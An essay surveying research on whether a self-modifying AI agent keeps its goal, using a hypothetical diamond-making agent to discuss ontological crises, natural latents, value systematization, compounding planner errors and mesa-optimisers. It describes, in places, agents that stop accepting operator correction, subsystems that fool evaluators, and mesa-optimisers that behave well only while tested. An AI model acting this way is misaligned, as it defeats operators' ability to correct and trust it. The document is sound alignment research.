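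Defenders of this view can also reply that people will see failures while they are still small. In the earlier example of self-repair, each rewrite added 5 to the agent's drift and each repair halved the total, which kept it within 10. Suppose the operators now make the repairs when they review the agent, and the agent stops accepting correction once its drift passes 25. If they review only every fourth rewrite, the drift rises to 20, falls to 10 and then passes 25 before the next review. A single rewrite that adds 30 passes the limit however often they review. The reply therefore holds when the agent changes in small steps and people review it often enough to act before it stops accepting correction.

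Operators also have to notice the drift before they can correct it. An agent whose concept of "operator" has shifted will still follow almost every routine order, because those orders come from the usual people through the usual channel. To find the fault, the operators would have to stage unusual cases, such as an engineer ordering a halt in person while a scheduling program tells the agent to carry on.

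Such drills help much less against the failure that Lucassen and colleagues describe, because it may not start small. The agent could pass every drill until a hard enough problem made it step back to the top of its stack and reconsider obedience itself. Herd suggests prompting models to reason about their goals during training and safety tests, so people can see the outcome before they rely on the agent. He warns that there are too many possible lines of reasoning to test them all.

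## Does a goal keep its meaning when the agent's concepts change?

Operators who ask an agent for more diamonds rely on it to mean the same thing by "diamond" as it did when they built it. The other three views also depend on that meaning staying the same. Omohundro's agent, for example, will defend its goal, but what it defends depends on how it interprets the goal at the time.

Suppose the diamond agent first models diamonds as clear, very hard stones and wants as many of them as possible. It then studies chemistry and replaces this model with one that contains only atoms and bonds. The new model predicts far more, but it has no entry for stones, so the agent is in an ontological crisis. It has to decide which arrangements of atoms are the stones it used to count before it can compare any two plans.

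It could count whatever looks clear and resists scratching, as the old stones did. Or it could work out what most of the old stones were made of and count that. These translations agree about an ordinary gem but disagree about other materials:

| Material | Clear and very hard? | Carbon bonded to four other carbon atoms? |
|---|---|---|
| Gem diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clear silicon carbide | Yes | No |
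| Black diamond | Hard but not clear | Yes |
| Carbon-14 diamond | Yes | Yes, if every isotope counts |
| Neopentane, a gas at room temperature | No | One carbon atom in five |

Arbital's definition of diamond would include the central carbon atom in each molecule of neopentane, a gas, because that atom is bonded to the molecule's other four carbon atoms. It would also exclude the atoms on the surface of a real diamond, which have too few carbon neighbours. Readers of the entry may decide exactly what "bound" means, provided that the definition doesn't reach an unexpected maximum at something people wouldn't call diamond.

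People have settled similar cases in different ways. When nineteenth-century chemists found that jade was two different minerals, jewellers went on calling both jade. But people who learn that a nugget is iron pyrites stop calling it gold.

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that these crises are several problems that differ greatly in difficulty. Sometimes the old concept reduces neatly to the new ones. Sometimes several different things fit it, as with jade, and sometimes the old and new concepts don't correspond at all. The context can also change while the level of detail stays the same, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another.

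### De Blanc's translation

Pärnpuu credits Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) with first defining the problem. De Blanc considers defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, because the set of possible sensations stays the same when the agent's model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and sensations are only a proxy for it. He prefers to define the goal in a model the designers understand and then translate it. In practice, they might translate it into a family of possible models before switching the agent on.

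His method covers agents whose models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model changes state, and the agent senses something that depends on the new state. For each action *x*, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A table A gives the probability of each sensation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same possible actions and sensations.

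De Blanc looks for two translations: *f*, which maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and *g*, which maps each old state to a distribution over new ones. (He writes them φ and φ⁻¹, but neither is the φ used to read the goal.) Both should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models have nearly the same structure, the translations should match their states nearly one to one.

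A good pair of translations lets either model stand in for the other. To test this:

1. Start in a state of the new model and translate it into the old model with *f*.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back with *g*.
4. Compare the result with what the new model predicts directly.

De Blanc runs the same test in the other direction, and also checks that the two models predict the same sensations. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q). This is zero when the probabilities p and q are the same, and it grows as q gives less weight to what p expects. He then chooses *f* and *g* to minimise the total:

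Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ g T₀ˣ f) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ f) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ f T₁ˣ g) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ g)

(His printed formula has an extra table in each sensation term, which makes the dimensions clash, but his prose describes this version.)

The old utility function then carries across. The value of a new state *s′* is the average value of the old states it translates to:

U₁(s′) = Σₛ f(s | s′) × U₀(s)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, A to D. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so U₀ is 1 in cell D and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers the corridor has five cells, 1 to 5.

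De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them by small changes. The best of ten runs gave this *f*:

| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Value carried across |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 |
| 3 | B (50.3%) or C (49.6%) | 0 |
| 4 | C | 0 |
| 5 | D | 1 |

The agent therefore walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect it to.

The translation is less exact in the middle. Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and steps right, which takes it to cell 4 in the new model. Cell 3 translates to B or C in the old model with about equal probability, and the step then leads to C or D. De Blanc's *g* translates D to cell 5, but it translates C to cell 4 with probability 71.5% and mostly to cell 3 otherwise. Going through the old model therefore gives cell 4 a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 36%. This adds ln(1/0.36), or about 1.02,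 to the total the program tries to minimise.

De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is accurate for the old cells, each of which comes back as itself at least 85% of the time, but it overstates the result for cell 3, which does so only 28% of the time.

### What the translation leaves open

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. The method takes too much computing for large models, and he leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, or if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths. The program also found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. An agent that settled on a different one might have ended up with a different goal.

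More computing would not remove all the ambiguity. In the old model, cell D is both the right end of the corridor and the place three steps from the left end. In the new model, the right end is cell 5 and the place three steps from the left is cell 4. The method matches D to cell 5, which looks the same to the agent as D did. If the designers had wanted the agent to stand under a lamp three steps from the left wall, they would have written the same utility function, with 1 for D and 0 elsewhere, and the agent would now walk past the lamp. De Blanc allows that stopping one step short of the end is just about plausible. Nothing in the two models or the old utility function shows which place the designers meant.

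A symmetrical model causes a similar problem. Suppose the old model contained two kinds of clear stone that looked alike and responded alike to every action, but the goal gave one kind a value of 1 and the other 0. Swapping the two kinds throughout *f* and *g* would leave de Blanc's total unchanged, because he designed it not to depend on names. The agent therefore couldn't use the method to determine which kind a given arrangement of atoms belonged to.

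The method also treats a vague concept as if it were an uncertain fact. If the agent had wanted to stand in C, cell 4 would be worth 1 and cell 3 about 0.5. A diamond agent that counted a carbon-14 stone as half a diamond would make carbon-14 stones whenever they took less than half the resources of ordinary diamonds. That may be a sensible compromise, but nobody chose the rate at which the agent trades one kind of stone for the other.

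### Judging by the original concepts

Benson-Tilsen suggests that the agent act only on results with a clear meaning in its original concepts, which avoids such compromises. De Blanc's translations offer one way to define "clear". The agent might accept a new state only if *f* maps it to a single old state with at least 95% probability. In the corridor, this rule excludes only cell 3. The agent's predictions could still use any concepts, so it wouldn't have to explain quantum experiments in outdated terms, unlike the version of AIXI that could represent only classical atoms.

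It is hard to decide how much of a result has to be clear. A new way of making diamonds might also produce radioactive waste, which the model of clear, hard stones can describe only as warm rock. The agent can do almost nothing if every consequence has to translate exactly into that model. But if only the number of diamonds has to translate, the agent will approve the process without considering the waste, and the rule will protect the diamond goal but not the people near the factory.

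A mistake in the translation can also make a bad plan look clear. Suppose the translation wrongly labels one material in 10,000 as diamond. An agent that compares a million materials will find about a hundred mislabelled ones, and it will favour whichever of them is easiest to make. Hibbard's model-based utility functions carry the same risk, since they match the designers' descriptions to structures in a learned model.

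Finally, the old concept may turn out to refer to nothing. Pärnpuu's example is an agent that has to find the sister of someone who has no sister. No state in any better model will count as success, so an agent that waits for a clear case of success will wait forever.

### Concepts that different learners share

Translation would be much easier if any good model of the world had to contain the concepts that the goal uses. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this is guaranteed. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that aren't directly observed. For the diamond agent, Alice can be the agent before it learned chemistry and Bob the agent afterwards.

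Suppose someone cuts two chips from the same stone, and Alice explains what the chips have in common by the stone's material. Her latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once she knows the material, studying one chip tells her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: either chip alone is enough to tell her the material.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, she could compute it from any latent of Bob's that also meets the mediation condition. A latent that fully explains the connection between the two chips must contain whatever both chips reveal, so Bob's latent contains it too. Even if Bob describes the stone entirely in terms of electrons, his description determines which material Alice would say it was.

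They also prove the converse, that only natural latents carry this guarantee. The rules allow Bob to use a complete description of the first chip as his latent, since knowing everything about that chip leaves nothing more to learn from it about the second. For Alice to recover her latent from his, she must be able to determine it from the first chip alone. Bob could equally have chosen the second chip, so her latent must satisfy the redundancy condition, which means she can determine it from either chip alone.

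The theorem also holds approximately, as the following example shows. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two batches usually have the same result. After seeing one, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result of a batch.

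Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is close to one half. Uncertainty about goals could easily be concentrated in a few cases too. Two learners might agree about nearly every stone and disagree only about black diamonds and carbon-14. A maximiser that finds one of the disputed cases easy to produce could fill the world with it, even if the average uncertainty is only 0.058 bits.

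Wentworth and Lorell think everyday experience suggests that learners tend to share concepts. Babies pick up new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have nearly the right concepts. Researchers looking inside neural networks find concepts that people recognise, and engineers can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works. This is good evidence about everyday concepts, but weaker evidence about an agent that understands the world far better than people do and pushes its goal to extremes.

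The theorem does not apply to every pair of observations, because some have no natural latent. When there is one, the theorem shows that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell say that the two learners must still find out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also covers only observations about which both learners make the same predictions. An agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts something better, such as the slow decay of carbon-14, and those are exactly the observations Alice and Bob disagree about.

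### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) describes how to organise the many concepts that most models contain. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations, a visitor who needs both notebooks gets the explanation twice. If differential equations have their own notebook, the clerk fetches the explanation only once.

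In an example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". This makes four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. Storing each word whole takes two bits per word, so a question about the first two words requires four bits. Those two words contain only three bits of information, because they share a topic. Storing the topic separately reduces the number of bits required to three, so the scheme that uses the fewest bits treats the topic as a concept of its own.

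Eisenstat proved that learners who organise the same information well enough will form matching concepts. Gillen and Chiang (2026) state the exact version in *A summary of condensation*. If two schemes both use the least possible information to answer every set of questions, anyone who knows a concept in one scheme, along with the broader concepts above it, can work out their counterparts in the other. Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Schemes this efficient are possible only if each observation that a concept helps to explain is enough on its own to reveal the concept, as the word "cat" is enough to show that the topic is animals.

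Real schemes are imperfect, so the match between them can be looser. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers someone who steps left or right at random. Two learners each summarise the walk by recording the walker's position, but at different times. Neither learner's records contain the other's, but a few records from one are enough to estimate each record of the other fairly confidently. A goal about where the walker is at noon could therefore survive as an estimate based on the positions at 11:50 and 12:10. It would be less precise but still about roughly the same thing.

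Demski warns that even a nearly perfect scheme isn't always possible, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. He also suggests treating the questions as the ones that interest whoever builds the scheme. This matters for goals because learners with different interests, such as a jeweller who asks whether a stone sparkles and a toolmaker who asks what it can cut, may end up with different concepts. Sorting abrasives for a year changed the questions the diamond agent had to answer, and that alone might have led it to reorganise its concepts around hardness.

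Kirchner tested how well various methods pick out concepts inside small language models. In one test, each prompt began with one of 50 words, and GPT-2 small had to recognise when that word was repeated. A sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's state by a few active features from a large set, found features for single words, such as "gym" and "pen". Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the state varies most, divided the words into broad groups and scored better. But the autoencoder did better on the openings of children's stories.

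Two methods can therefore divide the same network quite differently. This is consistent with Eisenstat's theorem, which applies only when both schemes score well. But Kirchner hadn't tested the theorem's main claim, that two such schemes agree.

### Accepting that values reorganise

In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo doubts that an agent's values survive a change of concepts intact. He expects the agent to look for simpler, broader values that include its existing ones as special cases, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare.

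Systematization trades off simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to keep one's current values and goals. How simple a value is depends on the concepts the agent uses. "Doing what God wants" is a simple value for a believer but a strange one for someone who doesn't believe in gods. A change in how the agent represents the world can therefore change which values look simple, even if nothing else about the agent changes.

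Suppose the diamond agent learns chemistry and notices that "carbon bonded to other carbon" is a simpler description than "carbon bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms". A goal based on the simpler description would cover every diamond the agent has ever wanted, but it would also cover graphite, which is much easier to make. An agent that cared enough about simplicity would adopt that goal and start making graphite.

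Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which a value becomes narrower. An AI that learned to value resources might then train in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money would earn just as much reward, and if it were the simpler value, the broader one could disappear.

One commenter asked why an agent would ever make such changes. If it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, it has no reason to start caring about a simpler W that generates them. It might use W as a shortcut, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Similarly, if you want one gear in a machine to turn once a minute, learning what the whole machine does wouldn't change how that gear moves or how fast you want it to turn. On this account, people drift towards abstract values only because they forget which values were shortcuts.

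Ngo replied that learning a higher-level concept can change the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people could see that organisms were well fitted to their environments, but their idea of fitness was mixed up with theology, and Darwin's theory showed that it hadn't been well defined. Learning more may even change what counts as the same gear. An agent may keep its old values, but they will make less sense and leave many cases undecided.

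The commenter is right that new understanding gives an agent no reason to change its answer in a clear case. But Ngo is also right that the old goal leaves some cases open, and the agent can decide those without reversing anything. The diamond agent decides an open case if it concludes that carbon-14 counts, but if it concludes that graphite counts, it reverses an answer it would have given without hesitation. The same kind of reversal happens in Ngo's example, where someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian and starts lying whenever it is useful.

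Designers could catch some reversals with the same fixed trays of stones that measure drift, but they would need to look at the agent's reasons as well as its choices. Ngo notes that an agent's behaviour may barely change when something it valued for its own sake becomes only a means to something else.

He accepts that his account is speculative, and he expects early AI systems with human-level abilities to be more conservative than people. Human brains are smaller and learn from less data, so people need simplicity more.

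### Whether agreement in prediction fixes the goal

Agreement in prediction isn't enough to determine what a goal refers to. Wentworth and Lorell start from this point, citing the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who argued that two theories can make the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. In the corridor, for example, an agent that wanted the right end and an agent that wanted the lamp would have made identical predictions and choices until the fifth cell appeared.

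Some statisticians go further. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who argued in 1984 that a latent variable contains nothing beyond what is already in the observations and the model. For example, saying that certain tests measure verbal ability is only shorthand for saying that their results are correlated. On this view, "diamond" in the agent's first model would be shorthand for the fact that certain stones were both clear and hard. If the agent then found a hard black stone, there would be no further fact about whether it was a diamond.

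Wentworth and Lorell's theorem partly answers this, in a way that is consistent with Everitt's view. A natural latent can be inferred from each observation separately, so it contains nothing beyond the observations and survives a change of model. The theorem therefore helps with goals about properties that can be inferred this way, such as what a stone is made of. It doesn't help with a goal of collecting only stones that their sellers obtained honestly, because no chip of a stone shows whether the stone was stolen.

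A theorem would be stronger evidence for convergence if it covered learners with limited computing power and still held when the new model predicts better than the old one. It would also need to limit disagreement about the particular outcomes that a determined maximiser would seek out, because the two models could disagree little on average and still classify the disputed stones differently. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* argues that machines need to compare diverse classes of observations to recover the true concepts behind them. If so, showing an agent many kinds of stone might do more to pin down its concept of diamond than improving its predictions about familiar stones.

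Kirchner proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their concepts agree as Eisenstat's theorem predicts. To test goals directly, researchers could train two networks on the same stones, one from photographs and the other from chemical measurements, until both predicted the stones' behavior equally well. They would define the goal in one network, translate it into the other, and use each network to search hard for the cheapest material that satisfies the goal. If both searches found real diamond, even though the training data included neither silicon carbide nor black diamond, the result would support convergence.

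Indeterminacy would gain support if both networks predicted well and organised their concepts efficiently, yet one chose diamond and the other silicon carbide. A single case might only reflect a poor translation. A proof that such pairs of models are common in ordinary environments would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that the agent could not learn which stones its designers meant just by predicting more accurately.

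## Does an altered or imperfect planner still serve the goal?

Even if the meaning of "diamond" never changed, the diamond agent could make fewer diamonds after each rewrite, because its goal affects its actions only through the planner. Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfect maximiser with the right way of valuing the future won't install a worse planner. But real planners make mistakes, and Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak found in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that one kind of imperfection can cause a significant loss even in an almost perfect agent.

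As before, an agent with discount factor γ can get at most 1/(1 − γ) units of utility from any point onwards. When γ is 0.9, the maximum is 10, which the diamond agent would get by making one diamond a day forever.

Tětek and colleagues compare four kinds of agent:

- An ε-optimiser has accurate knowledge, but its choices may be worth up to ε less than the best available.
- A misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
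- An ignorant agent has beliefs about what it will sense next that are wrong by up to ε.
- An impatient agent discounts the future too heavily.

The last three choose perfectly given what they know. Their losses don't grow as they rewrite themselves, whereas an ε-optimiser's losses can grow exponentially.

### How a small tolerance grows

Suppose the diamond agent can get at most 10 and tolerates a loss of ε = 0.1, or 1% of that. A loss that starts tomorrow counts γ = 0.9 times as much today, so the agent may accept a successor that loses 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, from tomorrow onwards. That successor may accept one that loses 0.1/0.9², or about 0.12, from the day after. After *n* rewrites the tolerated loss is ε/γⁿ, which is about 2.9ε after 10 rewrites. After 44 it is about 103ε, or 10.3, which is more than the agent could get.

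The paper's bound agrees with this. At step *t*, which comes after *t* − 1 rewrites, the expected loss is at most

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

An ε-optimiser that can't rewrite itself never loses more than ε, however late anyone checks.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound by constructing a series of policies, each of which installs the next. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies make a diamond a day and the rest make nothing. On the first day, the missing diamonds are worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the agent's tolerance, but on day 45 the agent loses everything it could still have achieved.

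By the first agent's own standard, the whole loss is small, worth less than 0.1 when discounted to the first day. If the designers care a hundred times less about day 45 than about day 1, they have lost very little. But if they added the discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computing, the agent has thrown away most of what they wanted. Heavier discounting also makes the tolerance grow faster. The tolerance reaches 100ε after 44 rewrites when γ is 0.9, but after about 460 when γ is 0.99.

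The bound also applies only on average, and an unlucky agent can lose nearly everything at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a warning lamp comes on tomorrow, and the agent is considering a successor that would stop making diamonds forever if it did. This would cost 9 diamonds' worth of utility with a probability of 0.01, or 0.09 on average. A perfect maximiser would reject the successor, but an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.1 might install it. (The example printed in the paper swaps the rare signal and the common one, but its arithmetic requires this version.)

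### Why limited knowledge does not compound

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function wants its successor to be perfect according to that function. If it optimises perfectly, it gets such a successor, so it makes the same kinds of mistakes on day 45 as on day 1.

The misaligned agent can still lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) through these mistakes, because it may overrate one option by ε at each step and underrate a better one by the same amount. With an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10. The bound is higher for wrong beliefs, since forecast errors accumulate the further ahead the agent looks. It is about 1.7 for an error of 1% and 6.2 for an error of 5%.

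Impatience can be even worse. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers a diamond a day for the next week, worth 5.2, to a diamond a day forever from the eighth day, worth 4.8. If the designers' discount factor is 0.99, they value the first option at 6.8 and the second at 93.2. The impatient agent will choose the first option whether or not it can modify itself.

For an agent with all four faults, the bounds for each fault add together, and only the first term grows with time. But this result assumes modification-independence, so it doesn't apply to the diamond agent that stopped counting synthetic diamonds after its world model was reorganised.

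### The worst case and the typical case

All these bounds describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say such agents won't necessarily do this badly. To lose everything by day 45, the diamond agent has to leave its whole tolerance unused until late. An agent that wasted a hundredth of a diamond every day would also lose 0.1 in total, but its daily loss would be the same on day 45 as on day 1.

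Exponential growth therefore requires errors concentrated late. Many practical planners save effort by examining distant consequences less carefully, which would produce such errors. But the model sets a maximum size for errors and doesn't specify their distribution, so it can't give the probability of a bad outcome. Tětek and colleagues suspect that a range of realistic models would show similar growth and call for a statistical analysis to find out.

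They also ask whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. In their model, this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its own fallibility is subject to the same error as the rest of its reasoning. They leave out correction by people, so the results don't show how an agent would fare if its operators reviewed it regularly.

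### Planners whose parts have aims

An ε-optimiser's errors needn't serve any purpose. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant consider a planner whose parts are themselves optimising for something, so its errors may push in a consistent direction. They call the problem of getting such parts to work together subsystem alignment.

An agent has to break a hard problem into smaller ones, and a part that works on a subgoal may pursue it without regard to the main goal. For example, an agent that builds houses shouldn't contain a sub-agent whose only goal is to build good stairs. Ideally, the sub-agent would build stairs that suit the house, but if it had to understand everything about houses, it would be a second house-builder and the agent would have simplified nothing. The subgoal therefore has to refer to the main goal without containing all of it, and nobody knows a general way to do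 this.

Agents also get such parts by searching for them. If the diamond agent can't work out how to run a furnace, it may try thousands of control programs and keep the best one. That program may itself be an optimiser, which Demski and Garrabrant call a mesa-optimiser. Its objective must have led to good results in the trials but is probably simpler than the agent's own. Suppose a steady temperature produced the most diamonds in every trial, and the winning program optimises for a steady temperature. If the agent later switches to a material that needs bursts of heat, the program will smooth them out.

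Demski and Garrabrant think the problem might not be very hard for parts that people design entirely, or for subgoals that an agent sets explicitly. Search is harder because an agent searches for a part when it doesn't know how to design one itself.

Selection can also favour parts that only look useful over useful ones. Suppose the diamond agent's planner has a module that proposes plans and an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds each will produce. The agent accepts plans with high estimates and occasionally replaces the proposal module with the variant that has had the most plans accepted.

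A bug makes the evaluator count diamonds from outside suppliers twice, once when the agent orders them and again when they arrive. One variant proposes sound plans that yield 60 diamonds each, and the evaluator accepts 70 of its 100 proposals. Another variant has drifted towards plans that rely on suppliers. These yield 30 diamonds each but score 60, and the evaluator accepts 95 out of 100. The first variant would bring in 70 × 60 = 4,200 diamonds and the second 95 × 30 = 2,850, but the agent keeps the second.

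The agent asked for plans that its evaluator would accept, and both variants supply them without having to understand the bug or intend to exploit it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the difficulty as getting a subsystem to do a task rather than "convince the wider system that I'm doing X".

Improving the proposal module can make this worse. Suppose the evaluator mistakes one worthless plan in 1,000 for an excellent one. A module that searches 20 worthless plans has about a 2% chance of finding such a plan, while one that searches 5,000 has a 99% chance. The agent may therefore do well for years with a weak module, then do badly as soon as it installs a stronger one. Demski and Garrabrant want designs to be robust to relative scale, meaning that they still work when one part becomes much more capable than another. In their example, one subsystem of an agent forms beliefs and another acts on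 them. If the second becomes too capable, it may find it easier to fool the first than to get results. They admit that treating the two subsystems as separate agents isn't very realistic, but ordinary selection among the proposal module's plans can produce the same conflict.

The agent could instead select modules by counting the diamonds that actually reach its stockroom. That would expose the double-counting, but the agent would have to wait for each plan to finish and couldn't reverse the damage from a disastrous one. It also wouldn't catch a mesa-optimiser that detects that it is being tested and behaves well until the agent has selected it.

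Longer trials don't solve this either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine searching for a program that prints only ones, when printing a zero would be a catastrophe and nobody can understand the code. Some programs print ones for a very long time and then print a zero. As program length increases, the longest possible delay before that zero grows faster than any computable function. So there is no workable rule for how long to watch a program before trusting it completely, and restricting the search to short or fast programs doesn't remove the difficulty.

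*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that check each proposed modification before adopting it. It shows that an agent's true score can fall because of the gap between the objective and the proxy used to measure it, even if the agent never modifies its goals. According to the paper, a better proxy can't close this gap by itself, and the agent also needs limits on computation, such as a finite set of proposals. In the diamond example, limiting the module's search to 20 plans protects the agent even though the evaluator's error rate is unchanged, but the agent will miss many good plans.

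### Rewrites that damage learning

A planner also depends on the agent's ability to learn from experience. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, examine how an agent might damage that ability through changes that each look like an improvement. They divide self-modification into five kinds:

- Algorithmic changes alter how the agent updates itself, for example how large its learning steps are and when it stops.
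- Representational changes alter the set of rules it can learn.
- Architectural changes alter how information flows through it, including its memory.
- Substrate changes alter the kind of computer it runs on.
- Metacognitive changes alter how it selects and approves other changes.

The utility function isn't on this list. Wang and colleagues keep it fixed, so any harm they find comes from the rest of the agent.

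A standard guarantee from learning theory is that, whatever source the data comes from, enough examples will very probably lead a learner to a rule almost as good as the best one available to it. Whether a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee depends on the capacity of its set of available rules. Capacity is measured by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

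Suppose the diamond agent can learn only rules of the form "a stone is diamond if its hardness is above *x*". By choosing *x*, it can label any one stone either way. But it can't label the softer of two stones diamond and the harder one not diamond, so the VC dimension of these rules is 1. If it may also add exceptions for individual stones, it can match any set of labels, and the VC dimension is infinite. It could then classify every stone in its records correctly and still be unable to predict whether the next one is diamond.

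The central result is that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of everything the agent could turn itself into. This limit can conflict with the agent's incentives, because extra capacity usually helps it fit the evidence it already has. Each new exception raises the diamond agent's score on its records, so it has a reason to keep adding exceptions until the records no longer support any general rule.

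Wang and colleagues show that most of the other kinds of change matter only through their effect on the set of rules the agent can learn. Changing the learning algorithm can't restore the guarantee once capacity is infinite. Moving to an equally powerful type of computer doesn't affect the guarantee, but moving to one with a fixed, finite memory can destroy it.

As first published in 2025, the theorem limited the capacity of each version of the agent separately. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, the 2026 journal paper, corrected this by limiting the capacity of all the versions combined. An agent that knows only one rule at a time has a VC dimension of zero in every version, so an inspector who looked at each version separately would find nothing wrong. But if the agent can rewrite itself to hold any rule, it can fit any records as well as the agent with unlimited exceptions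 can.

To preserve the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. It must keep the agent within a set of rules whose capacity the designers have limited in advance, and it must reduce the error on separate test data by more than chance could explain. Suppose every measured error rate is within 3 percentage points of the true one, and the designers want each change to bring a real improvement of at least 2 points. The old version's measured error may be 3 points too high and the new version's 3 points too low, so the measured improvement has to be at least 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30% and the best rule it is allowed has 10%, it can make at most (30 − 10)/2 = 10 such changes. The designers can raise the limit on capacity as the agent collects more data.

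In one experiment, an agent that kept adding capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent that followed the two-gate rule. This agrees with the theory, although the second loss is only about 14% lower, so the first agent's performance was far from collapsing.

There are two reasons to doubt that agents would often destroy their own ability to learn. First, large neural networks have enormous capacity and still do well on new data, because real data is much easier to learn from than the worst case. The 2026 version accepts this and claims only that nothing *guarantees* good results once capacity can grow without limit. Second, the proof that an agent will keep expanding its capacity until it loses the guarantee assumes that the agent's utility function directly rewards extra capacity. Without that reward, the agent may still expand that far, but it doesn't have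 to.

The agent in this model also accepts any change that provably increases its utility immediately. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine counts all the later effects of a rewrite, so it would refuse a change if it could prove that the damage to its learning outweighed the benefit. The tension between utility and learning is therefore another problem of short-sighted planning.

Damage to its learning that the agent doesn't foresee can also make the agent harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that safety measures such as training on human feedback are signals that the agent has to learn from. Suppose the operators show the diamond agent ten pieces of silicon carbide that it has wrongly labelled as diamond. An agent that learns by adding exceptions will accept all ten corrections and still mislabel the eleventh piece, so the correction fails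 even though the agent hasn't resisted its operators.

Wang and colleagues assume that the data comes from a fixed source and each example is independent of the others. An agent that acts on the world changes what it will see next, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the diamond agent. They mostly analyse one kind of change at a time, and they warn that several harmless-looking changes could together give the agent unlimited capacity. The designers would need one limit for the whole agent and a reliable way to estimate its capacity, which they don't yet have.

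### What the theorems cover and what checking adds

The goal-preservation theorems apply to a perfect planner that judges the future by its present goal and, as Everitt and colleagues assume, knows what each self-modification would do. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), states that his version of the result concerns agents that have unlimited resources and exist outside their environment. The theorems don't guarantee that an agent will keep its goal if it tolerates even a small error or selects its parts by a flawed test. They also don't cover rewrites that change what the agent can learn.

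The theorems also leave out some changes of decision theory. Suppose the manufacturer who predicts whether the diamond agent will run its press reads the agent's code *after* a rewrite. The rewrite then affects how many diamonds she makes. Modification-independence rules this out by assuming that a rewrite has no direct effect on the world. Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different actions in just this situation, so the theorems can't show which of them the agent should install.

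Designers could reduce the gap by comparing each new planner with the original one. In the earlier example, the agent's tolerance grew because losses far in the future looked small. A check can prevent this by measuring a new planner's losses from the day it takes over. Suppose the original planner, left unchanged, would lose at most 0.1 in any situation. If each version must come within 0.1 of the one before it, the 45th version could still lose up to 4.5. No version can lose more than 0.2 when left to run if each must instead come within 0.1 of the original. Even if the agent switched versions every day and ran each one on its worst day, it would lose at most 0.2 a day, which is worth 2 in total when γ is 0.9, however many times it rewrote itself.

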